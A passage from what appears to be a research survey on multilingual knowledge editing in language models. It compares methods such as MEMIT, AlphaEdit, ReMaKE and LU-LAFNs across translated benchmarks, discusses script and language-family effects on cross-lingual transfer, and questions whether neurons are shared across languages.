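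To find out why the edits stay separate, Hu and colleagues compared the weight changes that MEMIT made in one layer of Llama3-8B for the Chinese and English versions of the same edits. The cosine similarity between the changes was only 0.027 to 0.042, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means orthogonal ones. It stayed that low whether they made one edit or 1,000, which rules out overcrowding as the cause. Directions in a space with millions of dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, so it would help to know how similar the changes are for two English wordings of one fact.

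They then gave the model every fact in both languages at once. The combined change was almost exactly the sum of the two separate ones, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. The effects combined in the same way. Llama3-8B scored 63.21 in Chinese, the same as after Chinese edits alone, and 72.73 in English, slightly below its 75.47 after English edits alone. In this model, then, anyone who can state a fact in both languages can make both edits with little loss in performance. In Mistral-7B, the combined edit also carried over the damage, with a reliability of 6.73 in Chinese.

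### How far two rich languages can stand for the rest

Even for this pair, it is doubtful that English is the better edit language. In Bi-ZsRE, the evidence depends on a suspicious reliability column, in DocTER largely on how well ChatGPT extracts facts from documents, and in CLM-Bench on a higher floor for Chinese questions. With X-KDE, results in the two directions are almost equal. English may still have an advantage over languages with much less text than Chinese, but these studies can't show it.

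The finding that weight edits fail to transfer is better supported, since it recurs with different facts, models and methods. Edits that don't transfer from English to Chinese are unlikely to transfer more easily to Swahili. Results from Chinese may underestimate transfer to Spanish or German, where the survey found that edits transfer better.

The remedies are the hardest part to generalise to other languages. These projects all had access to models that write fluent Chinese and researchers who could check the output themselves. Wang and colleagues could choose between two versions of LLaMA with extra Chinese training. Hu and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings hold beyond Chinese and English. For a language in class 0 or 1, the approach behind X-KDE and CLM-Bench would fail at its first step, which requires a language model to write or translate the examples.

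## Test sets translated into five and twelve languages

A test set in only English and Chinese cannot show whether an edit that fails in Chinese would have worked in German or Turkish. MzsRE translates the zsRE questions into twelve languages, and researchers have used it to compare many multilingual editing methods.

### One English set in twelve languages

Wang, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, introduced MzsRE and an editing method, ReMaKE. Some of the zsRE test questions had several conflicting new answers, so they kept only one answer per question, which left 743 items. They used Google Translate to produce the Czech, Dutch, French, German, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Thai, Turkish and Vietnamese versions, and report no human revision of them. Native speakers had already checked the Chinese version, which comes from Bi-ZsRE. One item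 changes Henning Löhlein's birthplace from Bonn to Munich, and its portability question asks which German state he was born in.

Nine of the twelve languages use the Latin script, and eight are Indo-European. The other three scripts each appear in only one language: Russian, Thai and Chinese. The set has no Arabic and no language native to Africa or South Asia, so a method can get the top score on MzsRE without being tested on Hindi, Urdu or Swahili. Turkish and Vietnamese are especially useful because they share a script with English but are not related to it.

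### Looking the fact up in another language

Like IKE, ReMaKE puts the new fact in the prompt. IKE needs someone to supply the right fact with every question, whereas ReMaKE retrieves it from a store.

1. Keep the new facts outside the model, in any of the languages.
2. When a question x arrives, score it against every stored fact k with a classifier, f, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The classifier is a small multilingual model that Wang and colleagues trained on 10,000 other zsRE items and their Google translations.
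3. Take the fact with the highest score. If f(x, k) is at least 0.5, put that fact in front of the question. Otherwise, pass the question to the model unchanged.
4. Optionally, add 16 worked examples. In the bilingual version, each example gives a question and its answer in both the edit language and the test language.

The table gives reliability by exact match for LLaMA2-7B after English edits.

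| Test language | ROME | IKE | ReMaKE, no examples | ReMaKE, bilingual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 68.91 | 100.00 | 96.37 | 100.00 |
| German | 16.02 | 51.49 | 64.87 | 81.70 |
| Czech | 10.77 | 50.34 | 61.10 | 75.10 |
| French | 10.09 | 43.39 | 53.43 | 73.35 |
| Dutch | 15.48 | 44.26 | 54.91 | 72.68 |
| Portuguese | 12.11 | 38.09 | 54.51 | 71.20 |
| Turkish | 1.21 | 39.44 | 45.22 | 70.79 |
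| Vietnamese | 4.31 | 40.02 | 48.32 | 68.37 |
| Spanish | 12.25 | 36.45 | 52.62 | 68.10 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 3.86 | 27.73 | 62.58 |
| Chinese | 1.21 | 6.36 | 25.44 | 54.78 |
| Thai | 0.13 | 3.18 | 5.92 | 32.44 |

When the prompt includes the fact, scores depend more on script than on language family. Turkish and Vietnamese scores are about as high as Spanish ones, while Russian scores are much lower, even though Russian is related to English. This is probably because many of the new answers are names. In a Latin-script language, the model can often copy the name from the English fact, but in Russian it has to write Мюнхен for Munich. Bilingual examples, which show the model what kind of answer to give, more than double the Russian score, while examples in English alone lower it to 19.78.

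Thai still scores far below the other languages because the model fails to use the fact it is given, even though the classifier finds the right fact for 99.87% of the Thai questions. Thai also depends heavily on examples that resemble the question, and its score drops to 8.48 when the examples are chosen at random. On a second model, BLOOMZ-7B, Thai reaches only 7.54 even with well-chosen examples. Scores are higher in the opposite direction, when the question is in English and the stored fact is in another language. LLaMA2 then scores 49.26 for facts stored in Thai, 72.14 for Chinese, and above 82 for every other edit language.

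ReMaKE's locality is at least 93.94 in every language, because most unrelated questions reach the model unchanged. IKE, which always adds a fact, scores below 6 on locality in every language but English. ReMaKE still does poorly on portability. Without examples, it answers 34.59% of portability questions correctly in English, 18.30% in German, 5.38% in Turkish and 0.27% in Thai.

Retrieval would probably be harder in real use than in MzsRE, where the question and the stored fact are usually translations of the same English sentence and the store is small.

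### Keeping one language's edits from damaging another's

Methods that change a model's weights have a different problem when the model receives edits in many languages, because a later edit can undo an earlier one. In *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, Wei Sun and four colleagues at KU Leuven propose LangEdit, which adapts AlphaEdit by recomputing after every batch of edits the directions in which the weights may change. AlphaEdit computes these directions only once.

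Suppose the first batch is in English and the next is in Chinese. LangEdit averages kkᵀ over the keys of the earlier edits, together with keys for facts sampled from Wikipedia. It looks for directions that these keys do not use and builds a matrix P that keeps only those directions. For any earlier key k, Pk is therefore zero. The update for the Chinese batch is

ΔW = R Kᵀ P (K Kᵀ P + I)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys of the Chinese batch, R contains their residuals and I is the identity matrix. Since Pk = 0, multiplying k by the bracketed matrix or its inverse gives k. P then turns k into zero, so ΔW adds nothing to the layer's output for the English question. In practice the protection is approximate, because with so many keys, hardly any direction is entirely unused. The protection is also specific to the key of the edited question, and a rewording produces a slightly different key.

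Sun and colleagues made 2,400 edits in batches of 100, using 400 items in each of six MzsRE languages: English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. They chose these six because of the tasks they used to check the model's general abilities, so they did not test Thai, Turkish or Vietnamese. The results below are for Llama3-8B. The last column is the average F1 on four multilingual tasks, such as question answering and finding names in text.

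| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 31.15 | 31.01 | 31.93 | 69.30 |
| MEMIT | 1.45 | 1.46 | 0.67 | 4.54 |
| AlphaEdit | 80.34 | 75.84 | 30.91 | 60.59 |
| LangEdit | 82.54 | 77.53 | 31.90 | 66.24 |

The unedited model already scores 31 on reliability although the new facts are false, so the scoring probably gives credit for partly correct answers. Most of the protection comes from the kind of projection AlphaEdit already uses. LangEdit adds 2.2 points of reliability on Llama3-8B and less than one point on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-J. Its clearest benefit is on the other tasks, where it recovers more than half of the performance Llama3-8B loses with AlphaEdit. LangEdit takes about a fifth longer per batch.

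Protecting each language's edits from the others could also have prevented edits from transferring between languages. To check, Sun and colleagues asked questions in languages they had not used for the edits. Reliability was about 56 in French and Spanish and between 56 and 59 in English, German and Dutch, compared with 30 to 32 before editing. They did not report this test for Chinese or AlphaEdit, so it shows only that some transfer remains among related languages.

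A simpler method is to compute an update for each language separately and add the updates together. When Sun and colleagues did this with AlphaEdit in six languages, reliability was 45.35 and the score on the other tasks fell to 14.53. In *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Kunil Lee and three colleagues examined such combinations in all twelve MzsRE languages. They entered 700 facts in every language at once, for a total of 8,400 edits. In *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2025), Zhang, Liang and colleagues had also tested their method, LU-LAFNs, on MzsRE, but with one fact at a time.

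Lee and colleagues tried three ways to combine the updates: adding them, averaging them, and a technique called TSVM. TSVM keeps only the strongest components of each update and makes them orthogonal before combining them. Each of the three came in two variants, which differ in one term of the MEMIT update for language i:

Δᵢ = Rᵢ Kᵢᵀ (λC + S)⁻¹

C is computed from keys whose outputs should stay the same, and λ sets their weight. In the first variant, S is KᵢKᵢᵀ, computed from the new keys of language i alone. In the second, S is the sum of these matrices over all twelve languages, which the paper calls shared covariance. AlphaEdit has a corresponding term. The scores below are averages of reliability, generality, locality and portability over the twelve languages.

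| Combination | Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Average | 46.17 | 46.42 | 47.77 | 49.46 |
| TSVM | 55.44 | 54.16 | 55.52 | 58.17 |
| Sum, shared covariance | 59.62 | 57.96 | 61.00 | 53.65 |
| Average, shared covariance | 39.22 | 39.23 | 41.58 | 42.03 |
| TSVM, shared covariance | 50.29 | 48.46 | 55.28 | 57.42 |
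| Each language edited alone | 63.85 | 62.20 | 67.09 | 68.52 |

The formula suggests why the shared term matters so much. Suppose a fact has the same key in English and Dutch, and both languages need the same correction, r. If each update accounts only for its own keys, each supplies nearly all of r, and the sum is close to 2r. With twelve languages, the correction could be up to twelve times too large. If S includes both languages, each update supplies about half of r, and the sum is about right. Adding the shared-covariance updates gives exactly the same result as running MEMIT on all 8,400 edits in one batch. Averaging them shrinks a correction that is already the right size, which would explain the low scores in that row.

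Lee and colleagues did not measure how much the keys overlap, but an earlier result fits this account. On CLM-Bench, the English and Chinese changes were nearly orthogonal, and adding them together did little harm. MzsRE has eight related languages, whose keys probably overlap more.

Shared-covariance addition was best in three of the four settings. In the fourth, AlphaEdit on Qwen, both forms of TSVM did better, and Lee and colleagues could not say exactly why. No combination matched editing each language alone. The next table shows the shortfall with MEMIT and shared-covariance addition.

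| Language | Llama, alone | Llama, combined | Qwen, alone | Qwen, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.42 | 66.41 | 71.92 | 66.90 |
| Vietnamese | 60.17 | 54.76 | 61.95 | 53.60 |
| Turkish | 61.62 | 56.89 | 63.37 | 53.58 |
| Thai | 54.75 | 51.83 | 63.96 | 59.66 |

On Qwen, Turkish and Vietnamese lose more than any of the other ten languages. In the exceptional AlphaEdit setting, the Turkish score falls from 65.40 alone to 39.93 combined. An evaluation limited to LangEdit's six languages would have missed this. Thai scores are far higher here than with ReMaKE, but the two sets of scores are not comparable because Lee and colleagues average four measures and use teacher forcing, which makes the later pieces of a long Thai word easier to predict.

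### Family or script

Wei and colleagues built MLaKE, the five-language set, from facts that Wikidata records in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. ChatGPT wrote the questions separately in each language instead of translating them, and five specialists, one per language, then removed errors. The set has 1,072 single-step questions per language about the same facts, plus 4,072 multi-step questions that differ between languages. It still favours internationally known subjects, since a fact had to appear in all five languages.

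The table shows how often Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gave the new answer to single-step questions after MEMIT edits. A reply counts as correct if it contains the new answer or a listed alternative name for it.

| Edit language | English | German | French | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.47 | 34.98 | 25.56 | 12.13 | 14.93 |
| German | 44.40 | 59.51 | 27.15 | 9.89 | 11.94 |
| French | 37.78 | 29.29 | 51.12 | 8.86 | 10.35 |
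| Japanese | 6.62 | 5.04 | 5.41 | 20.24 | 8.68 |
| Chinese | 6.06 | 5.69 | 5.97 | 9.51 | 43.38 |

Transfer among the three European languages averages 33%. It averages 11% from those three to Chinese and Japanese, and 6% in the opposite direction. It is about 9% between Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated but share many characters. Wei and colleagues attribute these differences to how closely the languages are related. They also compared the 100 neurons that MEMIT changed most in another model, Vicuna-7B. English and French edits shared 21 of these neurons, while English and Chinese edits shared three.

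In MLaKE, however, the language families also differ in script. One edit makes Spede Pasanen the creator of Hannibal Lecter. Pasanen's name is written the same way in English, German and French, but the Japanese answer is スペデ・パサネン and the Chinese one is 斯佩德·帕萨宁. A model that has learned the new fact but gives the name in Latin letters would therefore be right in German and wrong in Japanese.

ROME's results on MzsRE help to separate the effects of script and language family. After English edits, ROME scored between 10 and 16 in the six other Indo-European languages that use the Latin script. It scored 1.21 in Turkish and 4.31 in Vietnamese, which share only the script with English, and 0.13 in Russian, which shares only the family. A shared script does not seem to be enough for weight edits to transfer, whereas for ReMaKE it largely was. A shared family does not seem to be enough either,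 but the evidence for this is weaker because it comes from Russian alone.

How well a model handles a language affects editing even when the edit and the test are in the same language. When Wei and colleagues edited and tested in Chinese with MEMIT, Vicuna gave the new answer 3.73% of the time and Qwen 43.38%. Vicuna's tokenizer splits the average Chinese subject into 11.77 tokens, compared with 5.17 for Qwen's. MEMIT takes its key from the subject's last token, which may carry little information about a name split into a dozen tokens. But Qwen also answered more of the Chinese questions correctly before any edit (57.00% against 36.94%), so the tokenizer may not be the main cause.

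### What a badly worded question costs

MzsRE's translations were not revised, so bad wording alone may lower its scores. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, measured how much bad wording can lower the scores of unedited models, using MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge. Its makers translated sentence patterns such as "[X] was born in [Y]" and then inserted names without adjusting the grammar. For example, the Russian pattern has a masculine verb, which is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya.

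Semenov and Sennrich filled in the English patterns and then translated the whole sentences with Google Translate. Llama 2 7B ranked the right answer against up to 50 wrong ones of the same type. The table shows how often the right answer ranked first.

| Language | Filled pattern | Whole sentence translated |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 |
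| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 |

The Indonesian score rose by 24 points, although the facts and the model were the same in both columns. Wrong words seem to have done more harm than wrong endings, since Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have little inflection, gained the most. In Czech, the pattern for capital cities used the word for financial capital, and correcting it raised the score on one relation from 52 to 89. On sentences about women's births and deaths, Google Translate usually chose the right verb form, but the score rose clearly only in Czech and fell in Ukrainian. Some of the gain is unrelated to fluency, because Google Translate sometimes added a hint, such as a word identifying a title as a film.

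MzsRE consists of whole-sentence translations, as Semenov and Sennrich point out, so it should avoid the worst of these errors. But a whole-sentence translation can contain a wrong word or a mistranslated name. Exact-match scoring may also reject a correct answer because its ending differs. In the four Slavic languages, Llama 2 ranked the inflected form of an answer well above the dictionary form, so a Russian reply meaning "in Munich" could count as an error when the expected answer is "Munich".

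Comparing methods within one language is fairly safe, since every method is tested on the same questions. Comparisons between languages are less safe because the wording of the translated questions can also affect scores. ReMaKE scores 13 points higher in German than in Vietnamese, but better wording added 18 points in Vietnamese. The 49-point gap between German and Thai is about twice the largest wording effect Semenov and Sennrich found, so bad wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

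## Methods that change neurons or layers for several languages

ROME and MEMIT compute an edit from a prompt in one language, and nothing in their formulas makes the edit carry over to another language. Between 2022 and 2025, five teams tried to design edits that account for other languages. Some trained on parallel sentences, some looked for neurons that several languages share, and one adjusted the model's attention. All five report gains, but some of their tests did not require the model to answer in the test language, and in others the model had already received the edit in that language.

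### LiME: an editor trained on many languages

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022) were the first to define cross-lingual editing as a task, in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*. They adapted hypernetwork editors such as MEND by changing the training data, drawing languages at random at each training step. For example, after an edit in English, the model must give the new answer to the same question in Chinese and keep its old answer to an unrelated question in French.

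They also added a mask for each edit language, because a multilingual model relies on partly different weights for different languages. Fine-tuning would change a weight matrix by a multiple of xᵀδ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient at its output (the direction in which training would push that output). LiME first rescales both vectors with masks learned for the edit language:

x becomes x + mₓ ⊙ x, and δ becomes δ + m_δ ⊙ δ

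The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Mask entries range from 0, which leaves a component's weight unchanged, to 1, which doubles it. A penalty keeps most entries at 0. The hypernetwork then computes the edit from the two rescaled vectors.

Xu and colleagues edited the last three layers of mBERT, an older multilingual model that fills gaps in sentences. They used facts in 53 languages from mLAMA and XNLI, a 15-language test where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives results for MEND, averaged over all test languages.

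| Editor's training | Edit language | mLAMA, new answer given | mLAMA, other answers kept | XNLI, new answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 24.76 | 61.09 | 84.90 |
| All languages | English | 99.58 | 75.76 | 98.16 |
| All languages | each in turn | 94.83 | 67.59 | 98.16 |
| All languages, with masks | each in turn | 96.12 | 69.20 | 98.42 |

Parallel training data accounts for nearly all the improvement. The masks add just over one point on mLAMA, although they improved another hypernetwork editor, KnowledgeEditor, by almost nine points.

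The score of 99.58 is less impressive than it looks, because neither the mLAMA test nor the XNLI test measures whether the model can express a new fact in the test language. Some names in mLAMA have no translation, so Xu and colleagues always took the name as written in the edit as the right answer. If an English edit moves the footballer Messi to "Paris SG", the right answer to the Chinese question is also "Paris SG", in Latin letters. After English edits, a model could therefore get full marks by always answering in English. In XNLI, the answer is one of three labels, which are the same in every language.

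### MPN: a new neuron for each edit

Si, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *MPN*, also used parallel sentences, but without a hypernetwork. They built on Transformer-Patcher, a method that adds one neuron to the model's last MLP for each edit and leaves the existing weights alone. If q is the vector that enters the MLP, the new output is

MLP′(q) = MLP(q) + a·v, where a = σ(q·k + b)

Training determines k, b and v, and σ is the MLP's usual activation function. Ideally, a is large for the edited question, so that v pushes the output towards the new answer, and a is close to zero for everything else. Transformer-Patcher trains the neuron on an English example. MPN also trains it on the same example in one other language, chosen at random.

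Si and colleagues tested MPN on mBERT with XNLI and XFEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They made XFEVER by machine-translating English claims into German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and did not check the translations by hand. For one experiment, they selected 722 claims that the model had misclassified in all six languages. The table shows how many of these it classified correctly after editing, and how many unrelated English claims it still classified correctly.

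| Method | German | French | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic | Unrelated, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.95 | 94.74 | 95.43 | 98.61 | 96.12 | 26.26 |
| Transformer-Patcher | 57.62 | 64.96 | 68.84 | 5.96 | 10.80 | 77.10 |
| MPN | 98.89 | 99.58 | 99.58 | 98.89 | 99.17 | 77.03 |

A neuron trained only in English corrected most of the claims in the three European languages but few in Chinese or Arabic. Fine-tuning seems to match MPN in every column but the last, where the unedited model scored 77.08. A model that reverses most of its true-or-false judgements will correct most of its errors.

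On XNLI, Si and colleagues published a score for each language, including Swahili. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Test language | Before editing | Transformer-Patcher | MPN | Net share of errors corrected by MPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.53 | 79.44 | 90.82 | 64% |
| Hindi | 61.00 | 61.32 | 75.39 | 37% |
| Urdu | 58.50 | 58.82 | 71.88 | 32% |
| Swahili | 49.82 | 50.08 | 58.04 | 16% |
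| Thai | 34.95 | 35.11 | 35.67 | 1% |

Thai was not in mBERT's training data, and a score of 35% is close to chance for three labels. Some of the Swahili gain comes from direct edits in Swahili rather than transfer. If each language was equally likely to be chosen, about one edit in 14 came with a Swahili example, and those edits alone could explain 3.6 of the 8.2 points. Si and colleagues measured locality only in English, so the edits may have damaged other Swahili answers undetected.

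### LU-LAFNs: following one edit

With LU-LAFNs, the editor supplies the new fact in every language. Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop these versions from interfering with each other. When they edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and Chinese together instead of in English alone, the average English score fell by 11.02 points with ROME and 9.55 with MEMIT, but rose by 1.07 with LU-LAFNs.

Take the MzsRE item that moves Henning Löhlein's birthplace from Bonn to Munich, and suppose the edit has to work in English and Russian.

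1. Collect wordings. A larger model, Qwen2-72B, writes 30 versions of the question in each language.
2. Count active neurons. Run these questions through Llama and, in layers 11, 12, 13 and 31, count how often each MLP neuron's activation is above zero. If nⱼ is the count for neuron j, keep the neuron when nⱼ / max(n) > β. With β = 0.1, a neuron stays if it is active more than a tenth as often as the busiest neuron in its layer.
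3. Keep the neurons that are on both the English and the Russian list.
4. Find the change. Let V be the values of these neurons at the last token of Löhlein's name. Search by gradient descent for one vector, ΔV, that makes the model answer "Munich" in English and "Мюнхен" in Russian when added to V. As in ROME, a penalty keeps the continuations of "Henning Löhlein is a" close to what they were.
5. Store ΔV outside the model, together with the English and Russian spellings of the name.
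6. When a question arrives, check whether it contains either spelling. If it does, add ΔV as the model reads the name. Otherwise, run the model unchanged.

The last step explains why locality is almost exactly 100% in every language. The unrelated questions concern other subjects, so they hardly ever trigger the edit. A question about Löhlein's profession would trigger it, but the locality score does not cover such questions. Zhang and colleagues also consider the exact match too strict. It can fail on grammar alone. For example, a Russian question containing "Москву", the object form of "Moscow", would not match a stored "Москва".

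The table shows reliability by exact match on MzsRE, after edits in all twelve languages.

| Test language | Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | Llama-3.1-8B, LU-LAFNs | Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | Qwen2-7B, LU-LAFNs | Bloomz-7B, MEMIT | Bloomz-7B, LU-LAFNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.43 | 98.12 | 89.37 | 99.46 | 95.83 | 98.64 |
| Turkish | 66.49 | 97.17 | 73.62 | 98.11 | 66.49 | 93.07 |
| Russian | 84.12 | 94.08 | 87.21 | 94.60 | 81.43 | 73.78 |
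| Chinese | 63.53 | 81.83 | 77.25 | 98.92 | 83.71 | 96.74 |
| Thai | 82.91 | 88.29 | 88.16 | 91.36 | 14.67 | 13.99 |

Bloomz mostly fails in Thai even though it receives the edit in Thai, which suggests that the problem is its command of the language. Reworded questions are also harder in Thai, where LU-LAFNs scores 66.35 on Llama, compared with 95.96 in English. Portability is about 2% on all three models.

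Averaged over the four measures and twelve languages, LU-LAFNs leads MEMIT by 19.5 points on Llama, 15.4 on Qwen2 and 9.4 on Bloomz.

LU-LAFNs is much weaker when the edit is in only one language. After English edits to Llama2-7B, its average F1 on Chinese questions was 37.34, barely above MEMIT's 36.56. That average includes locality, and if locality was again 100, the other three measures averaged only about 16.

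### MEMLA: scoring neurons and editing the best

LU-LAFNs selects neurons by how often they are active. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, instead measured how much each neuron contributes to the right answer. Let P be the probability of that answer, w̄ the neuron's normal value and w₀ a baseline value, taken when an uninformative marker replaces a word of the question. The neuron's attribution score is

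Attr = (w̄ − w₀) ∫₀¹ ∂P(w₀ + α(w̄ − w₀))/∂w dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the neuron moves from its baseline to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in P. For example, if changing this neuron alone raises the probability of "Dodoma" as Tanzania's capital from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is 0.3. In practice, a sum over small steps replaces the integral.

Neuron scores are higher in some languages than in others, so each language has its own threshold, set at a fixed fraction of its highest score. Neurons above the threshold in every language are called language-independent, and those above it in at least one language but not all are called language-specific.

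Xie and colleagues turned this into an editing method in *MEMLA* (2024). They fine-tune the model on the new fact with LoRA, a technique that writes the change to a weight matrix as a product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. A mask, M, then sets the change to zero except in the rows that belong to the selected neurons:

ΔW = Mₛ ⊙ (BₛAₛ) + Mᵢ ⊙ (BᵢAᵢ)

The first term edits the language-specific neurons (s) and the second the language-independent ones (i).

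The researchers built MKEB to test MEMLA. It has over 9,000 items in English, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Thai. ChatGPT wrote the English questions and rewrote any that broke the guidelines, and the researchers dropped items that still failed after three attempts. Each item also has a multi-step question.

The model was mGPT, which has 1.3 billion parameters. The scores below show how often an English edit made the new answer more likely than the old one.

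| Method | English | French | German | Russian | Chinese | Thai | Average without English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 35.25 | 40.20 | 44.00 | 49.70 | 48.70 | 55.05 | 47.71 |
| MEMIT | 99.80 | 88.85 | 79.90 | 59.05 | 59.15 | 60.85 | 70.50 |
| Fine-tuning | 97.45 | 81.90 | 79.00 | 66.05 | 64.40 | 61.30 | 71.48 |
| MEMLA | 99.85 | 86.10 | 82.90 | 67.80 | 67.55 | 61.80 | 74.38 |
| IKE | 99.50 | 93.75 | 97.25 | 94.70 | 94.65 | 67.10 | 92.34 |

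MEND averages 48 in the other languages even though it usually failed in English, because this score only compares two answers. MEMLA's 61.80 in Thai is therefore weak evidence of transfer. MEMLA beats plain fine-tuning by less than three points for English edits, but by almost eight for Chinese edits. IKE, which places the fact in the prompt, works far better than any of the methods that edit weights.

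Xie and colleagues report a locality F1 of about 9 outside English but give no figure for the unedited model, so readers cannot judge how much damage the edits did. On multi-step questions, edits made in English with MEMLA scored 13.72 in English and averaged 3.35 in the other languages.

### MEMAT: correcting attention heads

In *Mass-Editing Memory with Attention in Transformers*, Tamayo, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues (2025) edit the MLPs with MEMIT and then adjust 16 attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer. They worked with English and Catalan on Aguila-7B, a model based on Falcon-7B.

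They first insert 1,000 facts with MEMIT. For each attention head, they train a small classifier to detect from the head's output whether a sentence ends in the new answer or the old one. Classifiers for the best heads are about 80% accurate (chance is 50%), even when the edits were in Catalan and the sentences in English. For each of the 16 best heads, they learn a fixed vector that makes the new answers more probable when added to the head's output.

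No suitable Catalan test set existed, so the researchers translated a cleaned version of CounterFact with a model from Aina, a Catalan government project. They discarded sentences in which the answer no longer came last, since the model being tested has to supply it as a continuation. They also wrote two Catalan versions of each item, one per answer, because the answers can differ in grammatical gender. For example, "Toko Yasuda toca el" ("Toko Yasuda plays the") can continue with "piano", which is masculine, but not with "guitarra", which needs "la". After human review, 11,229 items remained.

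The table shows the effect of Catalan edits. The margin is the average probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, in percentage points.

| Method | English, new answer likelier | English, margin | Catalan, new answer likelier | Catalan, margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.5 | −6.7 | 25.5 | −7.4 |
| MEMIT | 88.8 | 31.9 | 97.4 | 67.0 |
| MEMAT, heads corrected in English | 90.7 | 43.8 | 97.6 | 73.3 |
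| MEMAT, heads corrected in Catalan on other facts | 89.8 | 42.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 |

MEMIT alone produces most of the transfer, and the corrected heads mainly make the model more confident. Corrections learned on one set of facts help just as much with another, so the heads can't be storing the facts. The corrected heads also widen the margin for true answers about neighbouring subjects, which suggests that they strengthen the model's recall in general.

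English and Catalan are an easy pair for MEMIT because most names are spelled the same in both. Tamayo and colleagues found that edits transferred clearly worse when the subject shared at most half its tokens between the two languages. They suggest that low overlap may explain the poor results between English and Chinese, and warn that their findings may not hold for other languages.

### Do languages share the neurons that hold a fact?

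LU-LAFNs and MEMLA both assume that a model stores a fact in neurons shared by several languages. Chen and colleagues found such neurons in mBERT and mGPT and reported that a single edit to them changes a fact in every language, but they compared only English and Chinese and used one question per fact in each language.

*One Mind, Many Tongues* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same research group, criticised both choices. A model can answer two wordings of one question differently, so locating neurons with a single wording is unreliable. The researchers used 7,849 facts in seven languages from four language families, with more than 170,000 questions, and accounted for how much each neuron's score varied between wordings and languages. Suppressing or amplifying the selected neurons still affected the same fact in several languages, and one edit could again change it in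 all of them. This is the best evidence that some neurons matter for a fact in more than one language.

It is much less clear that finding these neurons makes an edit work. Zhang and colleagues repeated their Bi-ZsRE experiment with different choices of neurons in the same layers. The scores are averages over both languages and all four measures.

| Neurons changed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Bloomz-7B |
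|---|---|---|---|
| Located as shared | 74.91 | 77.74 | 77.87 |
| The same number at random | 74.69 | 77.61 | 77.66 |
| All | 74.85 | 77.71 | 77.13 |

Random neurons do almost as well as located ones. The search is also barely selective at the best settings, keeping 68% of the neurons in each edited layer of Llama and 96% in Qwen2. A random choice of that size would include most of the same neurons, so comparing small sets would be a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues tried small sets of located neurons, and Llama's score fell to 50.56 with 1.6% of the neurons, but they report no random set of that size.

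The choice of layer matters more. Editing only layer 12 of Llama gives 73.35, while editing only the last layer gives 33.43. The LU-LAFNs results therefore show that one change in the right layers can produce the right answer in twelve languages when all twelve are used to find that change. The fact does not need to have been stored beforehand in neurons that the languages share.

Zhang and colleagues offer separate evidence for shared neurons, but it has a similar weakness. They ran about 100,000 English sentences covering 34 kinds of fact, and their Chinese translations, through two models and kept the neurons that were active most often in both languages. A neuron that is active for most of these sentences may respond to almost any text, and its activity can't show which fact a sentence states.

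MEMLA provides a more direct test, because Xie and colleagues also ran each of its two parts alone. After Chinese edits, the average score in the other languages was 60.86 when they edited only the language-independent neurons, 61.20 when they edited only the Chinese-specific neurons, and 65.52 with the full method. If the language-independent neurons were the main route between languages, editing them alone should have scored clearly higher than editing only the Chinese-specific ones.

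Chen and colleagues also found that a model can hold the same fact in two sets of neurons. It still answers correctly if either set is suppressed, but not if both are. An edit to one set could therefore leave the old answer intact in the other.

Results from weight edits also suggest that storage is not fully shared across languages. In *CLM-Bench*, the weight changes for Chinese and English edits were nearly orthogonal. Verma and colleagues found that an edit in one language often moves a second language's representation in a different direction than an edit made in the second language does. Durrani and colleagues, reviewing methods that edit weights, call shared representations "often weak or inconsistent".

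### What a new language would need

Most of these methods depend on text in each language they are meant to serve.

| Method | Models | Languages tested | Needed in each language |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiME | mBERT | 53 and 15 | parallel examples to train the editor |
| MPN | mBERT | 6 and 15 | translations of some of the edited examples |
| LU-LAFNs | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Bloomz-7B | 2 and 12 | the new fact, the subject's name and 30 rewordings |
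| MEMLA | mGPT | 12 | the question and its answer, to score the neurons |
| MEMAT | Aguila-7B | 2 | nothing beyond the edit language, but names should be spelled alike |

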